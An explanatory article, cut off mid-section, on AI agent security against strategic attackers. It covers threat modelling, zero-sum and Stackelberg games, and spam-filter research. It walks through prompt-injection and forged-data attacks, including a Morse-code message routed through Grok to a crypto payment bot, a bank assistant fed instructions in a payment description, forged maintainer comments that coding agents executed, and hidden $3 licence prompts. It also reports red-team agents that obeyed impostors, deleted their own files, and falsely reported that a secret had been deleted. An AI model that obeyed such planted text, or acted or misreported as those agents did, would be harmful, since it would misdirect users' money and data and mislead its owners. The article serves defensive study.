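# AI robustness against strategic adversaries: threat models, game theory and mechanism design

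## What changes when someone is looking for a system's mistakes?

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from those its designers expected. A strategic adversary, or attacker, is a person, or sometimes a program, that chooses such inputs on purpose to gain from the system's mistakes. Spammers do this to mail filters, and fraudsters do it to payment systems. An AI agent takes actions for someone, such as sending email or paying a bill, which gives attackers more targets because its mistakes can move money or leak files. The person or organisation the agent works for is its principal.

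Three older areas of research are relevant to the problem: threat modelling, from computer security; game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions; and mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules. All three start from the difference between accidents and attacks.

### Accident, change and attack

AI systems can fail badly without an attacker. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite this among several incidents that motivate their measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They gave 15 models the same tasks five times and found that a model able to solve a task often failed on at least one of the five attempts. Two years of new releases had improved overall reliability only slightly.

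Conditions also change after a system goes into use, so that the data it receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. Researchers call this distribution shift. Rabanser and colleagues imitated mild forms of it by renaming fields, changing date formats and rewording requests ("cancel my subscription" became "end my plan"). Most models handled the new formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied a good deal. Such shifts can do serious damage, but nobody plans them to cause failures; a supplier who changes a date format, for example, isn't trying to break an agent.

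An attacker wants the system to fail and watches the results. Rabanser and colleagues therefore exclude attacks from their study and measure behaviour under natural variation and incidental faults. In his 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier describes the ordinary reliability problem as programming "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, and the security problem as programming "Satan's computer", where they repeatedly go wrong in the worst way at the worst time.

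The second phrase comes from Anderson and Needham's 1990s paper *Programming Satan's Computer*, which includes an example from banking. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money, then taught others how to do it. At least two criminal trials followed, and the bank had to keep its machines online. Honest customers could have used those cards for years without finding the fault.

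### One failure in a thousand

Suppose a company's filter for fraudulent payment requests misses one in 1,000. A tester who tries 100 fraudulent requests has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. Once the filter is in use, the expected number of failures is the number of fraudulent requests times the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models. If 10,000 fraudulent requests arrive at random, about 10 get through, which the company's accountants can probably deal with.

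If one attacker instead sends all 10,000 messages, they can vary the wording until a version gets through. This takes 1,000 tries on average, with an even chance of success by try 693. The attacker then sends that version every time, so roughly 9,000 messages get through. The filter hasn't changed, and a fresh test on random requests would again show 99.9 percent accuracy.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call one crude way of looking for a system's mistakes the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered samples and hopes the system gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed had some reported errors on ordinary data, so all were vulnerable to it.

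The arithmetic assumes that the failure repeats, that the attacker can see it, and that nobody steps in during the first thousand tries. A company that bans a sender after three blocked requests greatly lowers the attacker's odds without changing the filter.

Real attackers seldom search blindly. Gilmer and colleagues took a well-known classifier of handwritten digits, trained to withstand small changes to pixels, and drew a line at a random angle across each image. Half the time, six or fewer tries produced an error. Some of the same researchers had earlier shown, on an artificial dataset, that an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) offers a partial explanation for image classifiers. If a model makes any mistakes on images with random noise,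 the geometry of high-dimensional data implies that small, deliberate changes to noisy images will also produce mistakes.

The two ideas of reliability have different definitions. Write *f*(*x*) for the system's answer to input *x*, *y* for the right answer, and *L* for the loss when they differ. Average-case loss is

E[ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) ],

the mean over inputs as they normally arrive. For the worst case, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give

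E[ max *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ],

where the maximum runs over every altered input *x′* that the attacker could put in place of *x*. A few hundred random samples will estimate the first quantity. The second calls for a search, and a search that finds nothing may only have been a poor one. Random testing is a weak substitute: as Carlini and colleagues work out, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

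A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigns each query its own probability of producing a bad response. An overall failure rate of one in 1,000 could mean that one query in 1,000 always fails, or that every query fails once in 1,000 runs. Ordinary users would notice no difference, but only in the first case could an attacker find a query that always fails. Jones and colleagues found that risk is often concentrated in the few worst queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their simulated attackers did not adapt, though, so the forecasts account for growing traffic but not for an opponent who learns.

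*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that not every system needs worst-case protection. Human judgement also fails in contrived cases, and the need for protection depends on whether the system operates where attack is likely enough. Keeping attackers away from the system may work as well as hardening it. Gilmer and colleagues include a comparison in which one hardened image classifier was worth its extra everyday errors only if attackers turned up at least 7.1 percent of the time. The argument seems right for a classifier inside a locked factory, but it helps much less with an agent whose work is reading what other people have written.

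### Why an agent reads what strangers write

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of available actions, such as searching the web, opening a file or sending a message. It writes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input as text. The model then writes the next action, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists uses including travel booking, research, negotiation and operating computers through screens designed for people.

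Most of these jobs require outside material. To find a quiet hotel, an agent needs to read what hotels and their guests have posted, and to sort out an invoice, it needs to open the supplier's email. The user cannot vet this material beforehand without doing the reading they wanted to delegate. The model receives the material as text, just as it receives the user's request. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in the material that makes the model follow the attacker instead of its principal.

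Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports benchmark figures from July 2026 for several models. Against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, and attackers allowed fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, attackers allowed fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. Fifteen independent attempts on GPT 5.6 Sol, each with a 3.1 percent chance, would have produced a success rate of about 38 percent. The lower observed rate suggests that some situations resist repeated attempts while others are fairly easy to exploit, a difference the single-attempt average does not show.

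### A game with four outcomes

So far we have assumed that the defender doesn't adapt. In practice both sides do, and game theory provides terms for describing this. For example, an agent might read email and web pages, while its operator can closely check only one of the two each day. Once a day, an attacker can plant a false payment request in either. A close check always catches it. A request that gets through costs the operator $400 if it came by email and $200 if it was on a web page, and the attacker gains whatever the operator loses.

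| | Attacker uses email | Attacker uses a web page |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator checks email** | $0 | $200 |
| **Operator checks web pages** | $400 | $0 |

The operator and the attacker are the players, and the rows and columns are their strategies. Each amount is a payoff that the attacker gains and the operator loses, so the game is zero-sum.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the operator always checks email, the attacker's best response is to use web pages. The operator's best response to that is to check web pages, but then the attacker does better with email, and the cycle repeats. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so none of the four cells is one.

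The game has an equilibrium once the players can choose at random. If the operator checks email with probability 2/3 each day, an email attack earns an average of 1/3 × $400, or about $133, and a web attack earns the same amount, 2/3 × $200. The attacker therefore gains nothing by switching. If the attacker uses email with probability 1/3, the operator loses about $133 on average whichever channel it checks, so it has no reason to switch either.

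The operator could have reached the same plan with the minimax method, which finds the most an opponent could take under each strategy and picks the strategy for which that amount is smallest. Always checking web pages risks $400 a day, always checking email risks $200, and the two-in-three mixture risks $133 on average. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite two-player zero-sum games, the smallest average loss the defender can guarantee equals the largest average gain the attacker can guarantee.

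Records of past attacks can be a poor guide to what to check, because the attacker's habits may well have been a response to the way the operator used to check. Suppose nine out of ten past attacks came through web pages. If that pattern continued, checking web pages every day would bring the average loss to $40 a day, far below $133. But once the attacker notices the change and moves to email, the loss is $400 a day.

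Few real dealings are strictly zero-sum. If each attack costs $50 to prepare, a successful email attack takes $400 from the operator but leaves the attacker with $350. Because the payoffs no longer cancel, the game is general-sum. In such games both sides can lose, or both can gain, as a buyer and a seller do when they agree on a price. Minimax can then be too pessimistic, because it assumes an opponent set on doing harm even at a loss, whereas a thief who has to pay for each attack may give up. The order of play also matters. The table assumes that neither side sees the other's choice first, whereas in a Stackelberg game one player commits and the other responds.

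### Three ways of working on the problem

A threat modeller first asks who could do what. Carlini and colleagues say a threat model should state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, partly so that others can test a security claim and prove it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks along similar lines and excludes ordinary inaccuracy as a different problem.

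The most common mistake at this stage may be protecting the wrong thing. Anderson and Needham describe prepaid electricity meters whose designers protected the amount of money encoded on each token but not the tariff. Fraudsters could make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per unit, which kept a meter running almost forever.

Game theorists take the players and their options as given and ask how each will respond to the others. Their answers depend on how well the players reason. Schroeder de Witt points out that classical security games assume perfect rationality, whereas real agents need time and computing power to work out a good strategy. Some theorists include these demands in their definition of equilibrium. An attacker who cannot work out the best response may do something else, which is not necessarily less harmful.

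Mechanism designers ask which rules would change the attacker's response. Suppose every unknown sender or publisher must pay $100 before the agent reads their material. With the $50 of preparation, an attack now costs $150 and earns $133 on average while the operator keeps to the two-in-three mixture. The attacker's best response is not to attack, and the operator spends no more on checking. Honest strangers also pay the $100 unless they get it back. Designers look for incentive-compatible rules, which make honesty each player's best strategy. They also need the power to impose those rules, and an operator has that power over an inbox but has little of it over the web.

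Schroeder de Witt argues that game theory and mechanism design each give only a partial view of systems of interacting AI agents, and that AI security research has mostly studied one model at a time. The hypothetical operator could soon run into these limits. If strangers can also put text in the agent's calendar, the table is missing a column for that route, and an attacker who uses it avoids both the random checks and the $100 charge.

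## What does an AI agent trust, and who can abuse that trust?

The operator in the inbox example left the calendar out of its table because nobody had listed all the ways a stranger's text could reach the agent. Security engineers make that list early, as part of a threat model, which is a written statement of what they are protecting, who might attack it, and what the attacker knows, wants and can do.

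### How to write a threat model

A threat model begins with the assets, meaning anything the owner would mind losing. For an AI agent, these usually include money, private files, the power to send messages in someone's name, and the agent's ability to keep working.

The attacker's goal comes next, and it should be specific enough for a tester to tell whether an attack succeeded. For example, a tester can try to get the assistant to pay an account that the user never chose to pay, but "misusing the assistant" is too vague to test.

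Attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters, its instructions and the software around it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Most real attackers are somewhere in between. A stranger who emails another person's assistant may never see its reply, but can subscribe to the same product and practise on their own copy. Security engineers therefore usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, and keep secret only what they can easily change, such as passwords and keys. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle for military ciphers in 1883.

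The attacker's capabilities are what they can access or influence, and how often. For example, an attacker might be able to send one email, send 10,000, or control a supplier's mailbox.

The last item is the trust boundary, where material from a less trusted source enters a part of the system with more authority. On an ordinary website, the form where visitors type is such a boundary, and the code behind it can check that a date field contains a date. An email assistant has a boundary inside every message, because the mail service supplies the sender's address and the time of arrival, while the sender writes the subject and the body. The language model receives all of this as one stretch of text.

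*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a compact threat model. It assumes that the agent, its tools and the websites it visits are honest and work properly. The attacker can write things that the agent will later fetch, such as a product review or an email, and knows the format in which the agent receives them. The attacker can't change the developer's or user's instructions, and wins if the agent does something the user didn't intend. The model doesn't cover a mail provider that cheats its own customers, so a defence that passes tests based on the model may be useless against such a provider.

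### An assistant that pays bills

Suppose a user lets an assistant read their mailbox and make payments from their bank account. Every Friday, the user tells it to pay the week's bills. It keeps notes between sessions and asks the user to confirm any payment over $500. Even this simple arrangement depends on many trust assumptions, which are things the assistant takes to be true without checking.

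| Trust assumption | Who could make it false |
|---|---|
| Requests typed into the assistant come from the user | Someone with the user's password or unlocked phone |
| The name on an email shows who wrote it | Any stranger, by choosing a misleading display name; someone who has taken over a supplier's mailbox |
| The text of an email is information, not an order | Anyone who knows the user's address |
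| The bill is for something the user bought | A fraudster who sends invoices at random; a supplier who pads the bill |
| The account number on the bill is the supplier's | Someone who can alter the bill before it arrives, including a dishonest employee of the supplier |
| The bank's transaction list contains only the bank's own words | Anyone who sends the user money and writes the payment description |
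| The assistant's notes record what the user wants | Anyone whose earlier message influenced the notes |
| The description of each software tool is accurate | The tool's publisher |
| The user will spot a bad payment when asked to confirm it | Anyone who can influence the summary that the user sees |

Some of these take much more effort to exploit than others. A thief can email instructions to thousands of assistants for almost nothing, whereas changing the account number on a genuine bill means first getting into somebody's mailbox or billing system. The second attack may be harder to notice, though, because the bill needn't contain any instructions. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that work over long periods, points out that an agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still send the money to an account the attacker chose.

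The assistant could compare each account number with the one it paid last time. This check assumes that the first payment went to the right place, and it doesn't help with new suppliers. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the user will have to sort out some false alarms.

A threat model for the assistant could require it to protect the user's money and mail from anyone who can email the user, including someone who controls a supplier's mailbox. The attacker has a copy of the assistant and can send any number of messages, but doesn't have the user's password and can't alter the bank's software. The attacker wins if money or mail goes to anyone the user didn't intend. This model leaves out a thief with the user's unlocked phone and the company that makes the assistant. Either omission may be reasonable, but the user can now see it and object.

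### Orders from strangers

Prompt injection comes in two forms. In direct injection, the attacker types the injected text into the agent, for instance to make a shop's chatbot break the shop's rules. The victim is usually the company that runs the chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in an email, a web page or a file and waits for somebody else's agent to read it. The victim is often the user, who has typed nothing unusual. Agents that act without waiting for a question are also exposed, because an attack may not need any input from the user (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

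An attacker's text can appear in places that look official. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, it read the payment description, and the instructions could turn its answer into a phishing message inside the bank's own app. The testers found this flaw before any known attacker did.

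In 1988 Norm Hardy described a related problem with a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for their debugging output. One user entered the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority.

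The bill-paying assistant is also a deputy, because it has the user's permission to spend money and a stranger who emails it does not. Hardy's compiler differs from the assistant in that it never mistook data for an order. It did what its programmers had told it to do, and the fault was that it used its own permissions for someone else's request. A model that never obeyed a stranger's instructions could therefore still be a confused deputy, which is one reason some designers prefer to limit an agent's permissions.

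In May 2026 an attacker exploited a chain of two such deputies and took about $200,000. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, automatically creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with its payment bot, and it had created one for Grok, the chatbot that answers questions there. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, the attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and published the result, a transfer order addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot treated Grok's reply as an instruction from the wallet's holder and sent three billion tokens to a stranger. The wallet held a membership token that gave it wider rights to make transfers. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that the attacker had put the token there, while The Insider reports that the attacker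 found it already in the wallet.

Bankr treated whatever an account posted as what its holder wanted. That is reasonable for most people's accounts, but Grok posts whatever strangers ask for. An earlier version of the payment bot ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but the new version lacked that protection. Bankr's developer said 80 percent of the money had been returned.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

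Companies seldom let outsiders attack a working agent and publish everything that happens, so Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents of their own for *Agents of Chaos*, using the open-source program OpenClaw. Each agent worked for a person, its owner, and ran around the clock on a separate virtual machine with its own files and long-term memory. The agents used email and the chat service Discord, and could run commands on their machines without restrictions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

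The paper presents eleven case studies of failures. Several concern non-owners, who had no authority to give the agents orders. Two agents ran commands, listed and moved files and did other tasks for a researcher their owner had not authorised. Another agent gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. The researcher had claimed to be in a hurry and had asked for a particular file format, as a colleague might.

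The wording of a request could matter more than its effect. The researchers planted a made-up social security number, bank details and medical information in one owner's mailbox. The agent refused when a non-owner asked for the social security number, but it sent the whole email with nothing removed when the non-owner asked for that instead.

A researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's, but the agent detected the impersonation because the account's permanent ID number had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of detecting the impersonation. There it accepted the name and obeyed orders to delete its memory and settings files and give somebody else administrative control. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID number in the agent's permanent instructions. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also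 takes orders by email would need another way to recognise its owner there.

One attack used the agent's memory. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server, and the agent saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a list of banned members, as well as special days with their own rules. When somebody reminded the agent to consult the constitution, it followed the edited version, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. Any agent that stores a link instead of the text itself assumes that the page will not change.

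Some agents did harm without any impersonation. One agreed to keep a non-owner's secret and, when it was pressed to delete the email containing it, wiped its own email setup. The owner lost the use of the agent's mail, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, although the agent had reported that it was gone. An owner who relied on such reports to detect attacks would have been misled.

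The researchers also describe five cases in which their attacks failed or the agents behaved better than expected. Instructions hidden in encoded text or in an image failed, as did more than fourteen variations on fake administrator commands. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email even after being told repeatedly that it was only an exercise. Another refused to alter stored emails directly, although it was technically able to. One agent warned another that a researcher was probing both of them, and they agreed on a more cautious policy.

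In the remaining case, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to believe it. They then checked by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor supposedly controlled, and took the reply as proof. They reached the right conclusion, but an actual impostor would have given the same reply.

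Many of the failed attacks used well-known tricks, such as fake system messages and coded text, while several of the successful ones looked like ordinary office work. This pattern seems plausible, since developers train models to recognise such tricks, but the study can't establish it. The researchers chose their methods as they went along, did not record every failed attempt, and worked with an early version of the software that often broke down. They say they wanted to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how common they are. A failed attack also doesn't mean that the agent was safe. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one of them succeeded by opening a new channel.

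### False facts and an unchanged task

An agent that has learned to ignore orders from strangers may still rely on information about who sent each message. Choi and colleagues call forging this kind of information agent data injection. For example, an email tool gives the model a record in which punctuation and labels separate the sender's address from the body. The mail service supplies the address, but the sender writes the body, so an attacker can imitate the separators there. The model may then read one email as two and believe the second came from someone the user trusts.

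Attackers have long used forged separators against databases and websites, where the separators work only if they match the expected format exactly. Programmers can therefore block them by altering certain characters in untrusted input. Language models are less strict about the format. When Choi and colleagues used altered or wrong punctuation in records of a common format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.2 in 36 to 43 percent of cases, depending on the characters.

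Their definition makes the difference from ordinary injection clear. Write *M* for the model's output, *I* for the instructions, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data, and *A* for the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of *U*. An attack that injects instructions succeeds when

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*),

so that the model responds roughly as if the user or developer had written *A*. Agent data injection succeeds when

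*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*),

so that the model responds as if one of its own tools had supplied *A* as a fact. Suppose the user tells the bill-paying assistant to pay whatever their accountant has approved. An attacker sends an invoice that contains a forged message from the accountant. The assistant pays, and as far as it can tell it has done exactly what the user asked.

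Choi and colleagues tried this on real products. Developers sometimes ask a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommends in an online discussion. The researchers posted a comment containing a second, forged comment under a maintainer's name, and Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the command in it. In another test, web agents had to summarise the reviews on a shopping page. One review contained a fake "read more" button, labelled with the number that the agent used internally for the real "Buy Now" button. Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser clicked it.

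Asking the user for confirmation helped little. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click on something without saying what it was or why. The coding agents gave a reason, but they had taken it from the forged comment, so a user who read it carefully would have found it convincing.

The shopping attack failed against another product, ChatGPT Atlas, because it gives page elements random labels that an outsider can't predict. The researchers also tested random labels on six models with simulated web pages. The attack worked 60 to 100 percent of the time with the right label, depending on the model, and never worked without it. The random label is the kind of secret Kerckhoffs recommended, because it is easy to change and useful even if the attacker knows everything else. It can't protect plain text that has no labelled parts.

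The researchers also compared the two kinds of injection on an agent that used GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking and similar tasks. Of 935 instruction injections, 0.2 percent succeeded, compared with 49.1 percent of 108 data injections. A filter trained to spot injected instructions flagged about a third of the instruction injections and none of the data injections. Only one defence stopped all 108 data injections. It strictly tracked where each piece of data came from, and it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5 to 36.5 percent.

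Such attacks may not succeed half the time in daily use, because Choi and colleagues wrote the 108 attacks themselves and assumed an attacker who knew the data format. That assumption is fairly safe for open-source agents and for programs that run on the attacker's own computer. For formats that exist only on a company's servers, the researchers had to get the model to reveal the details, which may not always work. The models tested also date from late 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports. Still, an agent with a near-perfect score against injected orders did badly against attacks that contained no orders, so a low attack success rate means little without knowing the threat model used in the test.

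### Six targets inside an agent

Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, sort attacks by the part of the agent's work that they affect. The paper, from Google DeepMind, has six classes:

- Content injection affects perception. The attacker hides text where software reads it but people don't see it, for example in a page's metadata.
- Semantic manipulation affects reasoning. A page full of confident or one-sided language tilts the agent's conclusions without giving any orders.
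- Cognitive state traps affect memory and learning, for instance through false statements in documents that the agent will consult later.
- Behavioural control traps affect actions, such as sending private data to the attacker.
- Systemic traps affect many agents at once. A false signal might send thousands of similar agents after the same scarce resource.
- Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to mislead the person who supervises it.

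The editable constitution in *Agents of Chaos* is close to the third class, and the coding agents' misleading requests for approval belong partly to the sixth. Many attacks fit several classes, as the paper acknowledges. The list is perhaps most useful for checking a threat model. For example, the threat model for the bill-paying assistant concentrates on messages, and a reader who checked it against the six classes would soon ask about biased reviews or the assistant's notes.

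The evidence is stronger for some classes of trap than for others. Franklin and colleagues describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical, and expect them to emerge as more agents interact. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes a stronger claim from Franklin on social media, that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. These claims can both be true, because a proof of concept shows that an attack is possible but not whether anyone would bother to use it.

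One technique in the paper also makes attacks hard to count. A website can try to recognise visiting agents and show them a different page from the one people see, so a user who opens the page to check what their agent read will find nothing wrong.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Its researchers first searched for phrases typical of prompt injections. A language model then judged whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. The phrase search alone would have been misleading, because most of the pages it found were articles about prompt injection.

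Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had hidden jokes that changed an assistant's tone, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business or stay off their site. One page lured agents to a second page that never finished loading. A few injections were attempts to steal data, and several were attempts to delete the user's files, but most of these looked like pranks or experiments by individuals. Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category had grown by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

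Google doesn't give the page counts behind the 32 percent increase, which could be a rise from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The search covered mostly static public pages, excluding most social media and all email, and it could miss injections with unusual wording. It may also have missed sites that show agents a special page, because they could have shown the archive's crawler the ordinary one. More importantly, Google counted only pages that contained an injection, not how many agents read those pages, how many obeyed the injections, or how many people lost money.

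The quality of the attacks may be changing. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, suggesting that someone was supplying tools. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing such tools to target AI agents.

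In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler describes a website it found that posed as documentation for programming software and used search-engine tricks to attract visitors. Text hidden from human visitors told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on the site with 26 language models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: two of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

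The company also tested a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they had the official site to compare it with. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other sources but without the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Having other pages to compare it with affected the results, just as knowing the last account number paid would help the bill-paying assistant.

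About 15 percent of the models (4 of 26) paid, but this isn't the share of agents that would pay in practice. Some models have far more users than others, and many real agents can't make payments or need approval first. The test payments used no real money. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the website asked for, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier scams.

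At least one later account is less cautious. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states in an AI-generated summary that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's post doesn't document any. Anyone counting losses from such databases would therefore include a theft that may never have happened.

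Counts could also be too low. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the scammers may have chosen small amounts to stay below agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. A $3 licence fee looks like any other software expense, and a user who left the purchase to an agent may never question it. To estimate real losses, researchers would need payment records, complaints from victims and a rough count of the agents that visited the sites.

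The Bankr theft was a real loss with a fairly clear cause. Two weeks after the first reports, somebody got into 14 other wallets at the same service, and the cause was less certain. In Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), the founder of a security company attributes the second theft to the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, while one victim suspected that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way. Bankr raised the possibility of malware. Only the first explanation would make the second theft a case of prompt injection.

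Attackers also used an AI tool in a far larger theft, of more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), they posed as company executives in a fake recruitment process and got an employee to download a malicious coding assignment. From that employee's computer, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two other engineers' machines. They may not have needed to deceive the model. If a tool accepts any request from an employee's computer, it will also accept requests from an attacker who controls that computer.

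## Why does it matter who moves first?

In the inbox example, the operator and the attacker chose at the same time, so neither could react to the other, but real attackers often can react to the defence. A spam filter may stay in use for months, and a spammer can open an account with the same mail provider, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. In effect, the filter's designer and the spammer are playing a Stackelberg game, with the designer as the leader and the spammer as the follower.

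The follower can look for gaps in whatever the leader has chosen. But the leader can choose with the follower's response in mind, and this is sometimes more valuable than being able to react. Which advantage is greater depends largely on what the follower wants, and researchers have made very different assumptions about this.

### Filters and spammers

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game. The filter used naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in honest mail, and adds up the scores. The filter moves first, and the spammer, who knows the scores, then looks for the changes that will get a message through with the smallest loss. In the main experiment, the spammer gained 20 for each delivered spam message and lost 1 for each added word, so he could add up to 20 harmless words per message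 without a net loss. The filter gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each spam message it missed and lost 10 for each honest message it blocked.

The filter then moves again. For each incoming message, it computes which spam messages the spammer could have started from and counts their combined probability as evidence of spam.

The test mail came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of them when the spammer changed nothing, and all 481 when the spammer added words. The filter that accounted for the added words missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

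These results depend on the filter moving last, against a spammer who thinks the old filter is still in use. Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue. The harmless words soon appeared in so much spam that they became evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while they looked harmless again. The filter's performance kept swinging between two levels.

The new filter can also miss spam that isn't disguised at all. It assumes that a spammer always disguises a message when the benefit outweighs the effort. The paper's formula therefore gives an undisguised message no chance of being spam if an easy disguise was available, so a spammer who didn't bother to add any words would get through. A provider could close this gap by running the old filter as well, but the gap shows that a best response to one opponent can be a poor response to another, even a less capable one.

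Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the designer think ahead. The designer commits to the filter's weights *w*, and the senders see them and rewrite their mail. Senders lose when the filter blocks their mail, and they also pay for rewriting it, with the cost growing as the square of the change. If *D*(*w*) is the mail that suits the senders best once they have seen *w*, and *C* is the filter's cost from its mistakes, the designer looks for

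min *C*(*w*, *D*(*w*)),

where the minimum runs over all possible weights. Honest and dishonest senders count as a single player in this model, but the honest ones have little reason to change anything. At the setting where rewriting was cheapest, senders added about 15 words to the average spam message and between one and two to the average honest one.

Brückner and Scheffer trained their filters on small samples of old mail from four collections and tested them on later mail, which spanned almost three years in one case. Counting only statistically significant differences, the best Stackelberg filter beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores the opponent, in 69 comparisons and lost in 6. It beat a filter designed for a sender who wants to do as much damage as possible by 48 to 9, and a filter based on a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side sees the other's choice,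 by 16 to 14. In this test, modelling senders' goals realistically seems to have mattered more than the order of play.

The spammers who wrote this mail had never seen any of these filters, though, and were adapting to whatever filters were in use at the time. The test shows that the Stackelberg filter held up over time, which is useful, but not how well it would do against a spammer responding to it. Tests of language-model defences can have the same weakness.

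### Training for the worst case

A designer who doesn't know what attackers want can plan for the worst. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did this for image classifiers by solving

min E[ max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

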